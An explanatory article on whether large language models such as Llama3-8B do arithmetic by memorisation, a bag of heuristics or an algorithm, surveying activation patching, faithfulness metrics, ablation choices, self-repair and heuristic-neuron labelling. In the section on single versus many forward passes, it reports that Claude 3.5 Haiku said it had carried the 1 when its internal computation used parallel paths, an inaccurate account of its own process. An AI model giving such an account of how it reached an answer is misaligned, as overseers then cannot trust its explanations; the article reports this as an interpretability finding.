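# Memorised heuristics or algorithms in large language models: evidence from causal interventions and from equivalent problems

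## What would count as memorising, using heuristics or running an algorithm

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers do not build in any arithmetic, yet when the input is "226 - 68 =", Meta's open model Llama3-8B continues with 158. The correct answer does not show how the model arrived at it, and knowing the method would help predict which other problems the model will get right. Researchers can investigate the method in two ways. They can intervene on the activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer, and record how the output changes. Or they can pose problems that are mathematically the same but look different, and compare the model's accuracy on them.

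The simplest explanation of the answer 158 is that the model memorised it. In that case, the line "226 - 68 = 158", or one very like it, was in the training data, and the model reproduces it much as a person recalls a phone number.

An algorithm is a general procedure, with defined intermediate values, that gives the right answer for every input in its range. School subtraction is an example, and its intermediate values are the borrows. To work out 226 − 68, the procedure starts in the units column, where 8 is larger than 6, so it borrows ten and writes 8. In the tens column it has to take 6 and the borrowed 1 from 2, so it borrows again and writes 5. In the hundreds column, 2 less the borrowed 1 leaves 1, which gives 158.

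A heuristic, in this literature, is a partial rule that responds to some pattern in the input and raises the score of every answer fitting that pattern. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a single unit in Llama3-8B that responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. If a second unit favoured answers ending in 8 when the operands end in 6 and 8, and a third favoured results from 130 to 160, each would favour many answers, but 158 would be the only one favoured by all three, even though no unit had computed the difference. Nikankin and colleagues attribute most of the arithmetic in the models they studied to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many such rules acting independently and in no order.

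### How much each method has to store

A model that memorised every addition with a sum of at most 999 would need 500,500 entries, one for each ordered pair of operands. There is one pair with the sum 0, two with the sum 1, and so on up to 1,000 with the sum 999. Column addition needs only 200 entries, one for each of the 100 pairs of digits without an incoming carry and one for each with it. The two numbers are the same for subtraction with results of zero or more. For sums up to 999,999, memorising would take about 500 billion entries, while column addition would still need 200.

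A bag of heuristics has no fixed size. In principle, 100 rules for ranges of ten and 10 rules for final digits would be enough to identify any answer up to 999. But a rule with a sharp border between 159 and 160 can fire correctly only if the model already has the answer almost exactly, so real rules will have blurred borders and a model will need many overlapping ones.

The count alone does not show whether a model has memorised its answers, because any finite range of problems could in principle be stored in a table. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) therefore says that a transformer can truly simulate an algorithm only when the claim covers arithmetic of unlimited length. No experiment can test unlimited length, so in practice the argument relies on the training data, which are unlikely to contain half a million sums written out. Earlier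 work, which *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) cites, found that accuracy on arithmetic rises with the frequency of the operands in the training text. Both memorisation and heuristics sharpened by frequent examples would produce that correlation.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a sign or a number. Llama3-8B has a token for every number from 0 to 999, so "226 - 68 =" takes four tokens and the answer takes one more. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, while Google's Gemma 3 gives each digit its own token. The difference matters here because column subtraction works on digits, so a model that receives 226 as one token has to recover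 the digits internally before it can use that method. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions from theirs.

At every token position the network keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module and a feed-forward module, or MLP, and both add their output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

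$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The stream after the last layer is therefore the vector of the input token plus everything the layers have added. This makes interventions practical, because a researcher can remove one term, or replace it with the corresponding term from another prompt, and then run the rest of the network.

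An attention module consists of several heads. Each head reads the streams at the current and earlier positions, weights them and writes the result to the current position. The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026) bases its theory of data flow in these models on this fact. In the example, the model predicts the answer at the equals sign, so attention has to bring the operands and the minus sign there.

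The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell) = \sum_n a_n\, v_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, which depends on the input, and $v_n$ is its output vector, which is fixed after training. After the last layer $L$, the model takes the dot product of the stream $h_L$ with a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Apart from normalisation, neuron $n$ directly contributes $a_n\,(u_{158} \cdot v_n)$ to the logit of 158. A researcher can therefore examine a suspected heuristic by finding the inputs on which $a_n$ is large and the tokens for which $u_t \cdot v_n$ is large.

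A forward pass is one run through all of a model's layers, and it produces one token. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so whatever it does to get from 226 and 68 to 158 must happen within them.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| | Inputs absent from the training data | Accuracy across equivalent problems | Removing a few neurons | Swapping an intermediate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Wrong, unless a near-copy was in the data | High on familiar versions, much lower with new names, numbers or wording | Particular stored answers disappear, others survive | There is no intermediate value to swap |
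| Bag of heuristics | Right where enough rules overlap, wrong in patches elsewhere | Varies with the patterns to which the rules respond | Accuracy falls mainly on inputs that fit the removed rule, and only partly | Scores shift towards a group of answers, without landing reliably on a predicted one |
| Algorithm | Right throughout the procedure's range | Equal, apart from slips | Every input that needs the damaged step fails | The answer becomes the one that the procedure gives for the new value |

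Swapping gives the sharpest test, because a researcher can use the proposed algorithm to predict an exact answer in advance. If Llama3-8B ran column subtraction, and a researcher replaced the internal signal "borrow from the tens" with "no borrow", the answer should change from 158 to 168. An answer of 161, or a general loss of confidence, would count against the proposal. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a swap of this kind outside arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state where Dallas is located. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento.

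The effects of removing neurons are harder to interpret. If a model runs a subtraction algorithm and some of its neurons handle borrowing, removing them will hurt only the problems that involve a borrow. Removing neurons that implement a rule for the pattern "units digit of the second number is larger" would have the same effect. Removal can show that certain neurons contribute to certain answers, but not how those contributions combine.

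Tests on unseen inputs have a similar weakness, because longer numbers also change the layout of the input. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates the two effects in small models trained on two-digit sums such as "49+07=056". It tests them on three-digit sums, with and without a carry into the hundreds, and on sums of numbers below 100 written in the three-digit layout. If a model fails on the numbers below 100, the layout is causing errors, so its failure on true three-digit sums is little evidence of how it adds.

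Finding the information an algorithm needs inside a network also doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, recovered the final digit of each operand from a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, but the final digit of the sum was nearly absent.

Equivalent problems come from templates. GSM-Symbolic, for example, is a benchmark that generates new school word problems by filling templates with new values, according to *The Readout Shortcut* (2026). A fall in accuracy on such problems is evidence against a reliable general procedure for the whole task. It doesn't distinguish memorisation from heuristics, since either would be expected to cause a fall. It also doesn't rule out an algorithm for part of the task, because a model may subtract without error but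 misread which quantities in the story to subtract.

### Where the categories run together

A rule can be both memorised and general. Pupils memorise the 200 entries of column addition, and the procedure that uses them works for numbers of any length. "An even number minus an even number is even" is a single stored rule with infinitely many applications. A bag of heuristics that covered every case would be as accurate as an algorithm, and could be distinguished from one only by its lack of ordered steps and intermediate values. Real models may fall between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of MLP neurons that produce the result for separate digit positions. This resembles part of column addition, but the groups work independently, whereas column addition passes a carry from one column to the next.

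One network can also contain two solutions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. The networks first memorised answers, then gradually built a general method that treats addition as rotation around a circle, and finally removed the memorised answers. The researchers confirmed the general method by ablation. While both solutions were present, "noise" from the memorised one badly hampered the general one, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains. A low score on unseen problems at that stage would have hidden a working algorithm. A search inside the network can also miss an algorithm, because many different circuits can implement the same one, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes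 about this task.

An algorithm can also run noisily. Bie and colleagues gave several leading models of 2025 sums of up to 100 digits, with 100 sums for each length. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model that did not run code. Most errors took one of two recognisable forms. The model either misaligned the two numbers or made a "close carry error", carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. These two forms account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

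If a model slips on each close carry independently with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1 per cent and $n$ at 15, that is about 86 per cent. The formula fitted Gemma 3 27B well, but several other models departed from it by slipping less often at the last close carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a model gets an output digit wrong in a sum of three numbers, its activations mostly still hold the correct column sum, so the fault usually lies in the carry.

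Falling accuracy on longer numbers is therefore weak evidence either for or against an algorithm. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models rely on error-prone strategies, and an imprecise heuristic would fail in the same place, because the boundary it has to detect lies between 9 and 10.

### One forward pass or many

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from comparing different things. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all open and mostly small models, on prompts whose answer is a single token. The model must produce that answer in one forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Most neuron-level work has this form, and Barez and colleagues say that most methods in circuit research explain why a model produced one specific token. Identifying the computation behind behaviour that spans many tokens remains difficult.

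Most benchmark work, by contrast, lets the model write out its steps before it answers. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. For 226 - 68, the model might write that 6 minus 8 needs a borrow and gives 8, then deal with the tens, then with the hundreds. The borrow is then in the input, and no single pass has to do more than one column. A very long sum without written steps falls somewhere between these cases. It takes many passes, but the model has to produce the leftmost digits first, while carries start on the right.

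A model that subtracts by heuristics in one pass may still run an algorithm when it writes out the steps. Heuristics may be accurate enough for single columns, and the written text can supply the order and intermediate values that they lack. So a model that reliably solves written-out problems may have no general method inside a single pass.

The steps a model writes out also do not show what happens within a forward pass. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, but Anthropic had found two parallel paths inside the network, one that estimated the sum and one that determined its last digit.

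## Finding the components that produce the answer

To learn how Llama3-8B gets from "226 - 68 =" to 158, researchers first have to find the parts of the network that matter for the answer. Their main tool is activation patching, which means replacing a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measuring how the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues used it in five steps:

1. Choose prompts that the model answers correctly. They combined numbers from 0 to 300 with the four basic operators, kept problems whose result is a single token, and used 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.
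2. Pair each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different result, such as "21 + 17 =". Run the model on it and store the activations.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace the output of one MLP layer or one attention head, at one token position, with the stored value. Repeat this for every component and position.
4. Average each component's effect over the prompts and rank the components. Those at the top form the proposed circuit.
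5. Ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly removes noise from those on which it guesses. This excludes few prompts for Llama3-8B, which gets 97 per cent of the additions and 96 per cent of the subtractions right. Pythia-6.9B gets 30 per cent of the additions and 4 per cent of the subtractions right, so its subtraction circuit is based on one problem in 25, and those problems are unlikely to be typical. A circuit found this way describes how the model reaches correct answers. Running the circuit on problems that the model gets wrong would show whether it gives the same wrong answers.

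The choice of counterfactual also affects what a result shows. "21 + 17 =" differs from "226 - 68 =" in both operands and in the operator, so a large effect shows only that the component carries some of this information. To find out which, a researcher has to vary one thing at a time. Interchange interventions are the most selective, because they swap a single hypothesised intermediate value.

### Measuring the effect of a patch

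Let $r$ be the answer to the original prompt (158) and $r'$ the answer to the counterfactual (38). $P$ is a token's probability before the patch and $P^*$ its probability afterwards. Nikankin and colleagues took their measure from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*:

$$E = \frac{A+B}{2}, \qquad A = \frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')}, \qquad B = \frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}$$

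$A$ grows as the patch raises the probability of the counterfactual answer, and $B$ grows as it lowers that of the original one.

Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.80 to 0.20 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.31. Then $A$ = 0.30/0.01 = 30 and $B$ = 0.60/0.20 = 3, so $E$ = 16.5. Nearly all of this value comes from dividing by the small baseline of 0.01. If 38 had started at 0.001 and still ended at 0.31, $E$ would have been 156, although the patch would have had almost the same influence on the answer. A patch that raises 38 from one in a million to one in a thousand and leaves 158 at 0.80 has an effect of about 500, even though the model would still answer 158.

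The formula simplifies to half the sum of two ratios, minus one:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right] - 1$$

$E$ can therefore never fall below −1 but has no upper limit, and a few prompts with tiny baselines can dominate a component's average. Dropping the −1 and taking the logarithm of each ratio reduces the influence of these prompts. The two versions of the example then give 2.4 and 3.6 instead of 16.5 and 156. Stolfo and colleagues also tried log probabilities and reached the same conclusions, and Nikankin and colleagues found the same top components when they measured effects on logits. So the rankings in these two studies look sound, but the size of $E$ means little by itself.

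### From the operands to the last token

Stolfo and colleagues had already mapped how information flows through GPT-J, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. They asked the models questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" and patched whole MLP and attention modules. In GPT-J, patching had large effects in the first MLP layer at the operand tokens, and in the attention modules of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. This suggests that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt, where MLPs turn them into a result.

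The late MLPs might, however, merely be passing the operands along. To check this, the researchers paired questions with different operands and the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the operands should still disturb the output, whereas patching one that carries the result should not. The late MLPs' share of the total effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale, fell from 40.2 to 4.4 per cent, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. The other three models gave similar figures. (Shares are the right thing to compare here. When $r$ and $r'$ are the same token there is no tiny baseline, so effects tend to shrink everywhere.)

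The late MLPs also mattered much less when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the prompt (8.7 per cent) or recall a fact (4.2 per cent). In Pythia-2.8B, the late MLPs' share on three-operand questions rose from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent after fine-tuning on such questions brought accuracy to about 40 per cent. These measurements locate where the result appears, but they would look the same whether the MLPs there held a table of answers, a bag of heuristics or an algorithm.

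### The circuit in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues found the same layout in Llama3-8B. Most MLP layers take part, but very few of the model's 1,024 attention heads do. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 are enough for multiplication. Three heads appear in all four circuits. One in layer 2 copies information about the operator to the last position, one in layer 15 does the same for the second operand, and one in layer 16 for the first operand. Performance did not change when the researchers blocked all earlier information from reaching the positions these heads copy from, so the heads carry information about single tokens and not about partly combined operands. These heads therefore first bring the two operands together at the equals sign, about halfway through the network.

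Before that, the first MLP layer adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8.

Nikankin and colleagues also used linear probes to locate where the answer arises. For each layer and position, they trained a probe to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 candidates from the layer's output. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onward. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran similar probes on the same model in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* and also placed the start of the computation at layer 16. Because the answer becomes readable where the late MLPs begin to have large effects, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these MLPs write it.

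They then patched the neurons of these layers one by one. The circuit's score stayed high when they kept only the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, and set the others to their averages. This result applies only to layers 16 to 32, because they left the earlier MLPs whole.

The top neurons differ somewhat between operators. When the sets for any two operators are combined, on average 54 per cent of the neurons belong to both. With sets of equal size, the two operators share about 70 per cent of their neurons, so the paper's figure of roughly 45 per cent unique to each operator seems too high.

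### What a faithfulness of 0.96 means

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues measure performance by $NL$, the logit of the correct token divided by the largest logit of any token. With $c$ for the circuit, $M$ for the full model and $\emptyset$ for a model with every component ablated,

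$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c)-NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M)-NL(\emptyset)}$$

$NL(M)$ is always 1, because the study uses only prompts that the full model answers correctly. The paper reports an average of 0.96 over the four operators, but the separate values (0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division) average 0.95.

Faithfulness does not measure accuracy, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 can get every prompt wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 158. With only the circuit intact, 158 has a logit of 24.5 and 157 has the highest logit, 25, so $NL(c)$ = 0.98. With everything ablated, 158 has a logit of 10 and the top token has a logit of 20, so $NL(\emptyset)$ = 0.5. Faithfulness is then (0.98 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.96, but the circuit's answer is 157. The same could happen on every prompt, so the simplest safeguard is to report the circuit's accuracy as well.

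The score also changes when the same number is added to all logits, even though the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, stay the same. If we subtract 24 from all the logits in the example, $NL(c)$ becomes 0.5/1 = 0.5, $NL(\emptyset)$ becomes −14/−4 = 3.5, and faithfulness becomes 1.2. So the formula doesn't confine the score to the range from 0 to 1, contrary to what Nikankin and colleagues say. Adding 100 instead would only move the score from 0.96 to 0.95. The problem arises when the largest logit is close to zero or negative.

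*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this ambiguity by first subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Another solution is to use the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a chosen wrong one, since a constant added to both cancels out. This difference has no upper limit either. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) has a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that its logit difference is about three and a half times the full model's.

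The scores also depend on which components the researchers left intact. The circuit that scored 0.96 includes every MLP in full, so its score mainly shows that the model can do without the specific output of about a thousand attention heads. In the neuron test, a score of zero corresponds to a model with everything ablated, but the tested model keeps its early MLPs and the circuit's heads. Naganna and colleagues use the same formula and keep all the attention heads. In both set-ups, a circuit with no late neurons might therefore score above zero. A fairer zero point would be the tested model with all its late neurons ablated.

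### What to put in a component's place

Ablating a component means giving it some other value, and there are three common choices.

| Replacement | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes, including what is the same on every prompt | The component may never be near zero in normal use |
| Mean over a set of prompts | Only what varies within that set | The mean may resemble no real activation, and it changes with the set |
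| Value from another prompt (resampled) | The original prompt's specific information | It brings in the other prompt's information, so single results are noisy |

In an arithmetic study, the next token after every prompt should be a number. Replacing a component's output with its mean over arithmetic prompts preserves the signal that a number comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to produce it. Zero ablation removes that signal, so a faithful circuit would probably need more components. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over prompts with all four operators, which removes information about which operator a prompt contains. Averaging over subtraction prompts alone would have preserved that information, and the head that reads the minus sign might then have dropped out of the circuit.

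Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices affect faithfulness scores. Their main case was a well-studied circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name (here, "Mary"). In the original test, which used mean ablation, the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Resampled ablation gave lower scores. Ablating connections between components instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100 per cent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Other combinations gave scores below zero.

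Even the order of averaging affected the faithfulness score. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's gave a lower score than calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages. On a few prompts, the percentage reached tens of thousands. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. Faithfulness scores from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the methods match.

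*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers one explanation of why the methods disagree. It uses pairs of statements that differ only in being true or false, and assigns a dose $\lambda$ to any value a researcher might give a component. At $\lambda = 1$ the component keeps its normal value, at 0 its value is midway between those on the two statements, and at −1 it takes the value from the opposite statement. The dose given by zero or mean ablation varies from prompt to prompt, so the same ablation removes more of the signal on some prompts than on others.

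### A cheaper approximation

Patching single neurons is expensive. Llama3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, so patching every neuron of 16 layers on 100 prompts takes about 23 million forward passes per operator. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt then cover all neurons at once. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the counterfactual,

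$$E \approx (a'-a)\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. At that point, the gradient of $E$ is exactly half the gradient of the logit of $r'$ minus the logit of $r$. The approximation is thus an estimate of half the change in the logit difference. For the patch worked out above it would give 2.4 at best, where the exact formula gives 16.5. The tiny baselines drop out, which is a side benefit, but the two methods can rank neurons differently even when the estimate is good. The estimate itself fails when the network responds to the change along a curve and not a straight line.

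Naganna and colleagues use attribution patching only as a first filter, to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer. They then patch those exactly and keep the best 200. The filter ranks neurons by the mean effect plus one standard deviation. This moves neurons with variable effects up the list, although the aim was to favour neurons with consistent effects.

### Components that compensate for a removed one

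Patching one component at a time can also miss components that matter, because others may compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues studied this self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They ablated each layer and compared the fall in the predicted token's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablating a layer also disrupts whatever depends on it.

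They traced the difference to two reactions. A later attention layer contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. For middle layers, these reactions together offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit, so removing a layer that directly contributed 10 points would lower the logit by only about 3. Rankings by $E$ use the output after such reactions, so they can underrate middle-layer components. The 70 per cent figure comes from factual recall and may differ for arithmetic.

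The compensating components are hard to find in the intact model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small, where three heads write the correct name. Removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. They tested how well different scores rank these eight above the other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores from the intact model reached 0.58 to 0.67. Their own method, which measures how much a head's ablation effect grows once the three main heads are removed, reached 0.94.

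Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues disagree. A component that switches on after a failure should do nothing over part of the dose scale and then rise. What they found, in four models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was mostly straight lines:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict "true" or "false", and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of them it was negative. Those 52 oppose the main signal all the time, and removing the signal only reduces their opposition. Ahmad and colleagues had picked components that write words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions don't carry over to whole models. But in the GPT-2 small circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also fit the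 linear relationship, all with negative slopes. This is hard to reconcile with full dormancy, at least for those seven. If compensating components are already active, researchers could look for them before removing anything.

Opposition of this kind seems common in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, most often at tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation.

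Self-repair affects the faithfulness test less, because ablating everything outside the circuit also ablates any backups there. A high score is evidence that the circuit is sufficient, but not that the model needs it, since other neurons might take over if it were removed. To test whether Llama3-8B needs its 200 neurons per layer, researchers have to remove them and measure accuracy. A small drop could mean either that the neurons matter little or that others have compensated.

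## Sorting neurons into heuristic types and removing them

For each operator, Nikankin and colleagues used patching to identify 200 important neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama3-8B, or 3,200 in total. They compared each neuron with a list of simple rules about numbers and labelled it with every rule it seemed to follow. They then removed neurons by label and recorded how many answers the model no longer got right.

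### How a neuron gets its label

Take one neuron, all subtractions with operands from 0 to 300, and the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180". The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on every pair of operands and record the neuron's activation at the equals sign. This gives a map with one operand on each axis.
2. Take the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the vector $u_t$ of every number $t$ from 0 to 999. This gives each number a score. Researchers call this way of reading a vector the logit lens.
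3. Make a second map, in which each pair of operands has the score of its correct result. The cells for 226 − 68 and 200 − 42 both hold the score of 158.
4. Multiply the two maps cell by cell. Apart from normalisation, each cell now holds the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of the correct answer.
5. Count the prompts that fit the rule. If there are $k$ of them, list the $k$ prompts with the highest values on the multiplied map.
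6. Divide the number of prompts that are on both lists by $k$. If the score is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

The multiplication in step 4 matters because neurons in Llama models can have negative activations. A strongly negative activation combined with a negative score for 158 raises the logit of 158, just as two positive values would.

Because both lists have $k$ entries, a score of 0.6 means that the neuron's top prompts and the prompts that fit the rule overlap by 60 per cent. A threshold of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for error. A neuron whose top prompts have results from 160 to 190 would score about 0.65 on the rule "150 to 180" and get that label. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose the threshold by estimating by hand how many wrong and missed labels each value would produce.

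Steps 2 to 4 apply only to what Nikankin and colleagues call direct heuristics. A direct heuristic neuron responds to a combination of both operands, and its output vector gives high scores to the matching results. One neuron in layer 31 is most active on additions with results between about 240 and 300, and it gives its highest scores to 254, 255, 253, 256 and 250. An indirect heuristic neuron responds to a single operand, and its output vector often has no visible connection with the answer. A neuron in layer 16 that responds to small operands gives its highest scores to 922, 169, 322 and 258. Nikankin and colleagues think indirect heuristic neurons supply information to later layers, so they label these neurons from the activation map alone.

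### The types of heuristic

The rules fall into five types, which the researchers drew up after looking through activation maps.

| Type | When the neuron is most active | An example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in a certain interval | Additions with results from 240 to 270 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder on division by a fixed number | Subtractions whose result is divisible by 8 |
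| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Additions whose result has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | Subtractions such as 45 − 45, for which the neuron favours 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Some of these neurons are surprisingly specific. One in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13 in multiplication, and the ten numbers it responds to most strongly, including 585, 936 and 637, are all multiples of 13.

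The multi-result type is weaker evidence than the others. Range and remainder rules are set before the neuron is examined, so the neuron may fail to match them. For a multi-result label, the procedure picks the two to four results that cover enough of the prompts whose answers the neuron promotes most. The label therefore summarises the neuron's behaviour on those prompts and doesn't test a prediction about it.

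Nikankin and colleagues used these types to label 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. A neuron can have several labels. They inspected the rest by hand and found no patterns they could clearly identify.

For 226 − 68, a range rule (results from 150 to 180) and a digit rule (results ending in 8) leave 158, 168 and 178. A modulo rule (remainder 2 on division by 3) then leaves only 158, since 168 has remainder 0 and 178 has remainder 1.

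If one neuron for each rule adds one point to the logit of every number it favours, 158 gets three points. 168 and 178 get two, and so do 152, 155, 161 and several others that satisfy the range and modulo rules. The right answer leads by only one point, so the model could get the answer wrong if one neuron fires too weakly. With hundreds of overlapping rules, the lead can be larger, so one weak neuron matters less.

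### How many labels would arise by chance

The 91 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many unimportant neurons would also get a label. Nikankin and colleagues do not report this, but part of the answer follows from how neurons are scored. If a neuron's activations had nothing to do with arithmetic, the $k$ prompts that activate it most would be a random selection. Its expected score on a rule would be $q$, the share of all prompts that fit the rule.

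For narrow rules, $q$ is small. About 9 per cent of the subtractions have results from 150 to 180, and about 10 per cent of the additions have results ending in 8, so a score of 0.6 on either rule is very unlikely to occur by chance. For "the first operand is even", $q$ is 0.5. About three quarters of multiplications have an even result, because one even factor makes the product even, so a random neuron should score about 0.75 on "the result is even" and get the label.

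For rules this broad, the neuron cannot even fail. Two lists of $k$ prompts drawn from the same $N$ must share at least $2k - N$ of them, so the score is at least

$$\frac{2k-N}{k} = 2 - \frac{1}{q}$$

With $q$ = 0.75 the minimum is 0.67, which is above the threshold. In division, over 99 per cent of the prompts have results between 0 and 100, and this range is also on the list of rules. The procedure as written would therefore label every multiplication and division neuron. Yet the paper shows an unlabelled neuron for each of these operators, so the code probably contains a restriction that the description omits. Anyone repeating the classification would need to know what it is.

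When Naganna and colleagues applied the same method to Llama3-8B, they labelled 594 of 784 addition neurons (76 per cent), 761 of 803 subtraction neurons (95 per cent), all 733 multiplication neurons and 424 of 768 division neurons (55 per cent). They had selected neurons that matter in sums, word problems and code alike, so their rates need not match the original 91 per cent. They also labelled every multiplication neuron in two smaller Llama models, but the rule "the result is even" would produce these perfect scores by itself.

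The large number of rules also makes accidental matches more likely. The modulo type uses the divisors 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15, which gives 83 possible remainders for the result alone. There are about 180 ranges for the result, plus the digit patterns and all the rules about operands. Ordinary neurons are also unlikely to behave like random noise. If similar numbers have similar representations in the model, many neurons will respond to some band of results, whether or not the model uses those neurons to calculate.

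A researcher can measure this base rate by running the procedure on randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. If 30 per cent of them get a label, 91 per cent is impressive, but if 85 per cent do, the labels do little to explain why the important neurons are important. Shuffling the cells of the activation maps would be an easier control, but it would destroy the smooth bands and so make the base rate look too low.

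### Removing one type of heuristic

A label describes when a neuron is active, but researchers have to remove the neuron to find out whether the model relies on that activity. The most important neurons are necessary as a group. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) picked the 320 neurons of Llama3-8B with the largest patching effects on addition and set them to zero. Accuracy fell from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, whereas zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1 per cent.

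Nikankin and colleagues asked a narrower question, namely whether each type of neuron matters on the prompts that fit its label. For each heuristic they collected 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not, all of which the model had answered correctly. They set every neuron with that label to zero and measured accuracy on both sets. On the fitting prompts, accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from a baseline that they give as 95 per cent. On the other prompts it fell less for most heuristics. (The baseline should have been 100 per cent, since the model had answered all of these prompts correctly. The figure of 95 per cent is also the average they report for the model's accuracy on arithmetic in general. Accuracy after the removal was therefore either 66 or 71 per cent.)

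The researchers give two reasons why the model still solved most of the fitting prompts. Some neurons do not fire on every prompt that fits their label, and several types of heuristic support each answer, so the remaining types may be enough when one is removed. One would expect both if the model used a bag of heuristics.

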